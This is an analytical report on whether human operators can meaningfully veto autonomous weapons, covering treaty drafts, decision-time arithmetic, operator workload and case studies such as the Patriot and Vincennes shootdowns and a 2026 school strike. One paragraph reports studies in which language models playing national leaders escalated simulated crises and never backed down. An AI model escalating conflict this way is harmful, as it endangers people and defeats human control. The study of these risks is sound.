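Switzerland, which presided over the conference, was more positive. Its foreign ministry called the decision a mandate to begin drafting and "a significant step forward," according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This is fair in that the previous mandate was only to formulate elements. But any single party can still block the result, including parties that oppose binding rules.

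Løvold concludes that states that want to protect people will have to look outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of a ban negotiated separate treaties on them in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither, and they could also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Another possible forum is the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. Its resolutions are not binding, but votes on them show how much support a treaty might have. The ICRC notes that 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee vote in November 2023. In November 2025, the same committee voted 156 to 5 for another resolution on the subject. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but joined Russia in opposing the 2025 one.

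### What a treaty on the draft's terms would require

A treaty that copied the July 2026 draft would require states to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and would include an ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. It would not require an operator to approve each target or watch each strike. How close these terms come to a veto depends on three matters that the drafts left open or governments disputed.

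The first is whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC told the September talks that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details may vary. It pointed out that some of the measures require only that users be able to do something, not that they do it. Canada and Israel denied that the list set out obligations that states must always meet, and Israel said that the United States and South Korea agreed with it. If their view prevailed, a state could join the treaty and still field a weapon that nobody could stop.

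It is also unclear whether a person or the weapon itself must stop the attack. If a treaty kept the December draft's "and/or," a Harpy-type drone could comply by destroying itself when its search time ran out. Its designers would have to add a data link if the treaty instead required that a person be able to deactivate the drone in flight.

Neither draft required that a person be able to stop a weapon before a particular strike. The December draft's "in a timely manner" could mean before a weapon hits the wrong target, or soon enough to prevent a second mistake. A ship's gun with a hold-fire control would probably comply under either meaning if the crew could stop the next burst. A swarm that a commander could switch off only ten minutes after its first drone hit a bus might comply only under the second.

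The drone that hunts soldiers would remain legal under the draft if its users could limit its effects and otherwise obey the law of war. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want to add a ban on such weapons. If governments accepted that ban, the drone would be illegal even with an operator's veto.

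## Does an operator have time to veto at machine speed?

An operator usually has time to veto a strike by a drone that can circle for an hour, but a crew defending a ship against a fast missile may have only seconds, or none. Operators can also run out of time when a swarm proposes many targets at once, even if each target could wait. Earlier warning gives the ship's crew more time to decide, and adding operators or limiting the number of targets gives the swarm's operators more time for each one.

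### How many seconds a ship's crew has

A missile's flight time overstates how long a crew has to think, because the ship's own equipment uses up part of it:

Time to decide = (detection distance − last safe intercept distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking and identification time − interceptor flight time

Suppose a ship's radar stands 20 meters above the water and a missile approaches 5 meters above the waves. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 kilometers away. (The usual formula, with heights in meters, gives 4.12 × (√20 + √5) kilometers.) The ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometers out, so the missile can travel at most 22.6 kilometers between coming into view and being hit. The system takes 8 seconds to track and identify the missile, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to reach it.

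| Missile speed in this illustration | Time to cover 22.6 km | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 300 meters a second, just below the speed of sound | 75 seconds | about 62 seconds |
| 850 meters a second, about 2.5 times the speed of sound | 27 seconds | about 14 seconds |
| 1,700 meters a second, about five times the speed of sound | 13 seconds | less than 1 second |

The US Navy has warned that low-flying hypersonic missiles may hit a ship as little as 10 seconds after rising above its radar horizon, according to a passage quoted in Isegoria's *They both fly low and move fast*. The equipment in the illustration would need 13 seconds by itself. A crew facing such a missile could neither approve nor veto the shot, and would have to decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode.

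Detecting the missile earlier can give the crew far more time than speeding up the software. Halving the tracking time gives them four more seconds, whatever the missile's speed. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 meters up could in principle detect the same missile from about 235 kilometers away. At 850 meters a second, that would give the crew more than four minutes, as long as the aircraft's data reached the ship.

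If the ship needs an operator's consent to fire and nobody answers within 14 seconds, it loses its last chance to intercept. With a veto, the system could fire as soon as it has identified the missile, so its designers choose how long it waits for an objection. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, calculate that a missile at the speed of sound comes 3.43 kilometers closer during a 10-second reaction time. In the 850-meter case, waiting the full 14 seconds lets the missile come almost 12 kilometers closer and removes any chance of a second shot. Designers therefore have good reason to keep the veto window short. An interceptor that can be aborted in flight would give the operator back some of that time to object.

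### How long people need to judge a target

People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light comes on, but a veto also requires them to work out what they are looking at. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars and found that they took just under three seconds on average. Those drivers could see the road, whereas a ship's crew has to identify an object that appears as a symbol on a screen.

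The best public combat figures on decision time come from the Red Sea, where American destroyers shot down ballistic missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to fire (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason said in the same program that the ship could detect the missiles when they were one to two minutes away. Most of the warning time had therefore passed before the captain decided.

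The captain of the USS Carney gave a similar figure, nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish." In that time, the crew had to establish whether the missile was inbound, whether the ship could reach it, and whether any sailors were on deck where the launch could hurt them (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*).

These officers were describing how much time they had, not how much time a sound judgment takes. Their target was also fairly easy to identify, since few friendly or civilian objects resemble a ballistic missile travelling at five times the speed of sound. A crew might need much longer to identify a slower object that could be an airliner.

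In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that the operators had approximately 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. That was about as long as the destroyer captains had. The Patriot displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training on a very complex system. Fifteen seconds may be enough time to confirm an obvious threat but not to discover that the computer has mislabeled a friendly aircraft.

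More time does not guarantee a decision either. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, and the first took about two minutes to arrive. Station HYPO, a naval history blog, describes what the crew did in that time. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. The crew then radioed the jet while the pilot was launching the second missile. When the lookout finally reported an incoming missile, nobody told the officer in charge of the weapons, and the missile hit seconds later. The crew lost most of the two minutes because it didn't know it had a decision to make. War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning* estimates that a Russian Kalibr missile could cover the same distance in 45 seconds.

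### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

If the software proposes six engagements a minute and an operator takes 20 seconds to review each one, the reviews require 120 seconds of work every minute, which fully occupies two operators. Twenty seconds is a short time for a review. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers in an active conflict who approved a system's targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly confirming a demographic characteristic without examining why the system had chosen them.

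Two operators would not be enough in practice, because proposals arrive at uneven intervals. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) uses the mathematics of waiting lines to study remote pilots who handle radio calls for several air taxis. If tasks arrive at random at rate λ and one person completes them at rate μ, that person is busy for a share λ/μ of the time, and each task waits an average of λ/(μ(μ − λ)) before that person starts it. As λ approaches μ, the wait grows without limit.

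The table applies the multi-operator version of this model to the rate of six proposals a minute. It assumes that the operators share one queue and that review times vary around an average of 20 seconds.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 67% | about 9 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | about 2 seconds |

If the three operators instead had separate queues, perhaps because each watched a different group of drones, the average wait would be 40 seconds. A weapon with a 15-second veto window would then often attack before an operator had opened the image.

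Saephan and Sadler also cite earlier findings that remote pilots perform worse when they are busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. By that standard, three or four operators would suit this workload, and a fifth would bring their busy time down to the 40% limit. A unit can't easily choose a number of operators that suits both quiet periods and sudden increases in work.

Even working without pause, a single operator could review only three of the six proposals each minute. The other three strikes would not happen if each one required the operator's consent, but would go ahead unreviewed if the operator had only a veto.

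### How many drones one person can supervise

A common way to estimate how many drones one operator can handle is to divide the length of a drone's full cycle by the part of it that needs the operator's attention. If a drone can work alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle (100 + 20) ÷ 20 = 6 drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that this method overestimates capacity because it leaves out the time drones spend waiting for the operator. Even in a highly automated system where operators only had to veto, capacity fell by 36% because drones lost time when operators didn't notice that a drone needed them. The same cut would reduce the six drones in the example to about four.

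Experimental estimates of how many weapons one operator can supervise vary with the task. The studies that Cummings and colleagues reviewed put the limit at about five combat drones attacking air defenses, eight munitions searching a wide area, or twelve Tomahawk missiles that mostly flew themselves. The figure for the searching munitions assumed automation that did not yet exist. In one group of experiments, with up to four drones, operators performed better and understood the situation better when the system needed their consent than when they could only veto its actions. In another study, a veto helped operators schedule and carry out tasks for several drones, probably because they had fewer approvals to give, which matters more as the number of drones grows.

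A field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021 seems to contradict these limits. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their title's question with "Yes!" Two trained commanders took turns directing a swarm of ground and air robots through a virtual-reality headset. Software estimated their workload 12,181 times from body sensors and other measurements, and classed them as overloaded in only 3.2% of those estimates.

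The commanders managed this by ordering a tactic, such as surveying a building, and letting software choose which robots would carry it out. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. An engineer on the project told Popular Science, in *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals."

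The exercise is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it did not test whether that person could stop a mistaken strike. Printed tags represented enemies and civilians, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table. Real drones have to tell a farmer from a soldier, and they make mistakes that a commander would need to catch.

### Vetoing a batch or a whole mode

If 50 drones each propose a target, a single operator needs almost 17 minutes to review them all at 20 seconds each. The operator could save time by approving or vetoing targets in batches, or by deactivating the swarm. But batching makes only the veto faster, not the review, since someone still has to look at all eleven images to find a school bus among ten army trucks.

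Vetoing a batch also stops the sound strikes in it. Suppose the operator does spot the bus, in a batch of five. Vetoing only the strike on the bus loses nothing of military value, vetoing the batch loses four sound strikes, and deactivating the swarm loses 49. An operator who is only fairly sure about the bus may stop one strike but hesitate to stop 50.

Software could sort the targets and show the operator only the doubtful ones, which might cut 50 reviews to five. This works if the software's confidence scores are reliable. The operator would not see a bus that the software labelled as a truck with high confidence.

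The Pentagon's solicitation for Swarm Forge, a drone swarm program, asks for "minimal operator intervention" but says that the drones will remain under "meaningful human command," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). It also asks for learning in the field that can adjust confidence thresholds and target types during a mission. If those thresholds determined which targets an operator saw, changing them could reduce that number without the operator noticing.

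Drone swarms that could outpace an operator are mostly still in the future. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current swarms as one operator with several platforms and says that neither side has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software for up to 690 drones, but a typical mission uses three: one for reconnaissance and two bombers. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* reports that Swarmer's operator sets the target zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the video and can abort the mission, all of which a person can still do with three drones.

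### Attackers can usually wait

A drone that circles for an hour gives its operator far more time than an incoming missile does. If it finds a truck after 20 minutes, a 20-second review uses less than 1% of its remaining flight, and the drone can follow the truck in the meantime. Designers can also require the operator's approval before the final dive, when there is still time to refuse. If the operator can't veto the strike, the likely reason is that the link has failed or that too many other drones need review at the same time.

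An attacker may have little time to act, because a missile launcher may fire within a minute or a car may reach a tunnel. But attackers can choose how many drones to launch, whereas defenders can't choose how many missiles arrive. The 2025 paper *Human-controllable AI* proposes reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to what people can supervise. This suits attackers better, since a commander with three operators could release the drones in smaller groups.

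The pressure against this comes mostly from staffing. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer and a commander. According to Defense One (2026), American commanders cannot spare troops to fly drones one at a time, so the Pentagon has run a competition for software to coordinate whole fleets.

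### Does a faster rival force everyone to drop the veto?

The argument that waiting for an operator puts a force at a disadvantage is strongest where both sides shoot at each other within seconds. If two equally good air-defense systems face the same salvo, the one that waits 14 seconds longer before each shot will intercept fewer missiles. Faster software also makes the operator's review a larger share of the total time. When finding and approving a target takes ten minutes, a 20-second review adds about 3%. If software cuts those ten minutes to 30 seconds, the same review adds about 67%.

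McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely. CSIS, writing about the same war, argues instead that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," because Russia learns from every autonomous attack and the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating.

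The evidence from Ukraine supports a race toward autonomy, but jamming and the shortage of operators have driven it more than the need to save seconds. A commander can still keep a veto when the link works and an operator is free. CSIS recommends experiments on American training grounds, where the military could measure how much a veto slows a unit down. Such measurements would help because few public figures show how many engagements a force loses by keeping a veto.

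Even where speed decides the outcome, a military can detect threats earlier, add operators or use the automatic mode only against incoming missiles. The claim that rivals force it to give up the operator's veto is therefore convincing for a ship's gun firing at missiles, but much weaker for a drone hunting trucks.

### Could machines start a war before anyone steps in?

The opposite worry is that machines on both sides could escalate a conflict before people can intervene. This is often called a "flash war," and Asaro compares it with the stock market's 2010 flash crash. According to findings that two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published that September, a fund's automated program sold a very large number of futures contracts, and high-speed traders' programs bought them and rapidly resold them to one another. Prices in that market stopped falling after the exchange's software paused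 trading for five seconds.

If two drones each answer the other's move in two seconds and an operator needs 20 seconds to understand what is happening, the drones will make ten moves before the operator makes one. But shells and missiles take time to fly, so a fight over several kilometers would move more slowly than trading between computers. The crash was also easier to stop and undo. The exchange could halt every trader at once, and regulators found that exchanges later canceled many of the most extreme trades, whereas a missile strike cannot be reversed.

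The most direct evidence comes from a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Players acted out a crisis in East Asia in which both sides used autonomous systems, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This makes the danger plausible, but the result of a single game depends heavily on its players and on the rules for how the machines behave.

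More recent studies replace the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run simulated countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying, and none ever chose to give way. These results are good reasons not to let such models decide whether to go to war, but they are weaker evidence for a flash war, because the models played national leaders taking turns, and a person could have stepped in between any two moves. There is no publicly known case of autonomous weapons on opposing sides escalating a real conflict this way.

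If it did happen, a pause like the exchange's would probably help more than a veto over each strike, since it would not depend on an operator reacting in time. An exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, but two navies would have to agree to one and trust each other to keep it. If only one navy programmed its drones to stop for five seconds after the first shot, its enemy would have five seconds to fire.

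## Do operators stop wrong strikes when they have the time?

Operators often fail to stop wrong strikes even when they have time. Crews with a minute or more to decide have fired on a friendly jet and an airliner, and reviewers who probably had hours approved a school as a target. Some saw only the machine's mistaken output, some had learned to trust the machine, and some misread correct data. In experiments, people also tend to defer to machines that are wrong, although most participants were students or members of the public. Training helps if it includes the machine's mistakes. Crews that rightly hold their fire seldom make the news, so the public cases can show how a veto fails but not how often.

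### One minute to identify a Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

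The crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for Patriot operators in that war. Waiting might well have saved the jet, because the ministry found that the computer would probably have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

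The crew checked the target, but the check could not reveal the mistake. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended toward its base. Its transponder did not answer because of a fault the airmen didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the jet as friendly.

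According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, so requiring consent would not have helped. A US Central Command inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The order that fired a missile

Commanders then tried to give themselves a second look before each shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The attempt failed, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and studied both shootdowns for the Army.

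On April 2, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

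Standby was a sensible default because nothing could fire until a person acted. It failed because the director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, but Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Neither accident surprised him. In 1992 he had written a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and a member of the team that later investigated told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

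After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. The batteries launched nothing more in that war. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission, and that luckily no more came.

### The airliner that was climbing

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. An operator picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and the crew labeled the airliner an F-14.

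As the aircraft approached, crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up, as though to attack. The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, checked the recordings of the ship's Aegis system and found that the airliner had been climbing steadily at an ordinary speed. Captain Will Rogers had a little under four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the remark.

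Someone did raise the right objection, but it came during a gun battle, alongside an apparent military code and reports that the aircraft was diving. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, Commander David Carlson watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that people could read the situation correctly, at least on a ship that was not fighting.

Aegis had the right altitude, but the ship's large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To tell, a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended adding this information to the large screens. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how the military buys and develops software, uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as two of its four cases. It argues that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute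 to such accidents, and that "human error" is therefore an incomplete explanation for either.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed an incorrect classification of the aircraft. The Vincennes crew had correct data but acted on a wrong interpretation of it. A better sensor could therefore have saved the Tornado, but perhaps not the airliner.

### Twenty seconds per name

Software that recommends targets for people to approve provides evidence of how people review a machine's choices when no missile is coming at them, although it is not an autonomous weapon. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that officers had approved people on Lavender's list as targets after about 20 seconds, mainly checking that the person was male. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence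 officers, said that the list had at one point reached 37,000 people and that the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

The army disputes this. In a response quoted by The Cove, it called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it." It also called the reported figures baseless and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of the review could be partly true, since the officers were describing what they did and the army was describing what its rules require. No independent audit of the review is public.

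If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were wrongly on the list. Checking a target's sex would reveal when the software had mistaken a woman for a fighter, but not when it had mistaken a man for a fighter with the same name. Limiting the check to 20 seconds was also a choice, because a strike on someone on the list could wait until the next day.

The Cove also cites an explanation beyond lack of time, which Peter Layton gave in writing for the London think tank RUSI. Layton argues that software favors what it can count, draws people toward the easier target, and encourages them to accept its output and act on it.

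### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States. It reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The investigators said US forces had acted recklessly (Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026)). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

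The mistake began years earlier. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had long shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because the military's systems did not share it.

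The AI involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and identifies the unit best placed to strike each target (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Bloomberg reported in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. According to EconoTimes's summary of that report, some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Work on target lists that once took hours took minutes, and the military's civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

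Earlier, in March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, had reported the same from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They thought software that compares old and new satellite photographs pixel by pixel might even have caught the mistake. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

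The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People left a wrong record in the database, Maven apparently passed it on as a recommendation, and the people who reviewed the target did not catch it. It is still unclear whether the reviewers would have looked harder at a list compiled by hand. The Pentagon's report might answer this, but the department had not published it by late October. Members of Congress say a first version was ready in April, according to Egypt Independent.

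Time was probably not the main constraint. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Decoder reports that the AI suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take about 333 hours, or about 42 people working one eight-hour shift, which is a modest staff for the opening of a war. Reviewers might have caught the mistake by glancing at a recent photograph of the playground, but not by spending 20 minutes on the old database entry.

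At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their warning, because a strike of that kind already requires human approval, not just the chance to veto it.

### What happens when a machine disagrees

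Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors, which single cases can't, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

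Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, was most likely among people who knew a little about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the system, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be. A short introductory course might therefore leave operators at the level of knowledge where they are most likely to trust the system too much, although the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

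*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to a strike decision. Its two experiments had 558 participants, students in the first and online volunteers in the second. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or ally, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds.

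When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers had tried to make them take the task seriously by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike leaves.

Because the robot's advice was random, the result looks worse than it would with a good machine. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, participants who always obeyed it would have scored 90%, well above their score alone. But they would have stopped none of its mistakes, so deferring to a machine can be a reasonable way to get more decisions right and still make the operator useless as a safeguard.

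Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If weapon operators respond to rarity the same way, the earlier calculation was too generous in assuming they would still catch half of a better machine's mistakes.

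### Do trained crews do better?

Students and online volunteers are poor substitutes for a Patriot crew in some respects, because they have no experience with the weapon, no teammates and no reason to fear the consequences. But they also haven't spent months learning to trust a machine, as the Army's crews had, so studies of them could overstate or understate the problem.

Published experiments with trained weapon crews are scarce. Airline pilots may be the closest professional group that has been studied. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down, even though other instruments showed that it was fine. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance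 made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, though they still did not check everything. The experiment was small and did not involve weapons, but it supports the British inquiry's complaint about training that neglected false alarms.

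The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003. Hawley reports that trainees now practice situations like the two shootdowns and learn to question the system's labels. But the courses are not much longer, and soldiers move to other jobs before they become truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still had accidents of the same kind, particularly when events did not follow the test script. These tests are closer to combat than any laboratory study, though Hawley gives no error rates.

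Experience may therefore help mainly with situations that resemble the training. Hawley writes that crews who learn by rote become "brittle" like the software, because both fail when something unfamiliar appears. This seriously limits a veto, since unfamiliar cases are where the operator is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

### Blaming the person with the button

After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the interceptor after launch. The board thought there had been enough evidence to stop it. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

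In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the organizations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light showed that a signal to close had been sent to a valve, not that the valve had closed.

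Operators can be at fault. Ramos, the platoon leader whose soldiers fired on the wrong position in Afghanistan, immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He had the authority to hold fire and could have asked for another check. Fault is less clear in the F/A-18 case. The tactical director gave the order that led to the launch, but someone had designed the system to turn an instruction to get ready into an instruction to fire.

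*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) offers some evidence that the public judges accidents this way too. The study was about cars, so it is only a guess that people would judge weapons the same way.

A nominal veto makes it easier to shift responsibility to the operator, because the record of a wrong strike will show that the operator did not object. Hawley writes that officials and developers have claimed "positive human control" over air defenses when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station." After Minab, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. He may be right, but that person may still have had no way to learn that the building was a school.

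A fair inquiry would ask what a competent operator in the same position could have seen and done in the time available. If that operator could have seen or done nothing useful, the blame belongs with whoever designed the arrangement, approved it or kept using it after the warnings.

### When an operator is likely to use a veto well

The most famous human override was of a missile warning, with no weapon in flight. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, that he did not fully trust the system because it was new, and that ground radars showed nothing. He could have been wrong, but he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites.

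An independent source of information is probably the most important condition, because without one the operator can only repeat the machine's mistake. A drone operator could use live video clear enough to tell a bus from an army truck, and an air-defense crew could use flight plans and data from other radars. Displays must also make the evidence easy to use under stress, which the displays on the Vincennes did not do for altitude.

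Operators need to practice catching the machine's mistakes, in varied forms and often enough to keep the skill. Instructors could plant false targets during exercises and quiet shifts, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans. This would also help make up for the rarity of real mistakes, and it would show commanders how many mistakes each crew catches.

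Operators may judge better if they record their own decision before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues found that people judging criminal cases were less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong advice before deciding than when they saw it afterward. But deciding first isn't always enough, since Holbrook's participants did so and still deferred to the machine.

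Operators must be able to stop a strike without first proving that the machine is wrong, and without expecting punishment if the machine turns out to be right. This is easier to arrange when waiting does little harm, as is usually the case with a circling drone. The Army's instruction to engage early was harmful in the Tornado case, but it might have saved lives if the target had been an actual anti-radiation missile.

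Records also need a visible mark of their weaknesses. The Cove proposes flagging a recommendation when the origin of the data is unknown, when an ally supplied the data, or when the model was recently updated. The flag would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review afterward, but it would not stop the strike. A similar flag for old records might have prompted someone to look at Minab again.

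Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Albergotti's sources suggested that a second program could catch errors that tired reviewers miss. It will help most if it works from fresh imagery, because a program that relies on the same outdated database would confirm the same wrong target and give the reviewer another reason not to object.

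## What limits set in advance could do the work of a veto?

Limits set before launch can replace a veto where little is likely to change, such as over open sea. They are weaker in a town, because they mostly protect against mistakes that somebody foresaw.

Most of the proposals come from humanitarian and research groups and from the UN talks. Drafts from the talks list limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, worked with the ICRC on a longer list that adds fail-safe mechanisms and no-strike lists (SIPRI 2020).

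### A smaller area and a shorter search

A commander can program a drone to attack only inside a marked area and only for a set time. These limits partly replace an operator's ability to react to events, because fewer things can change during a short search of a small area.

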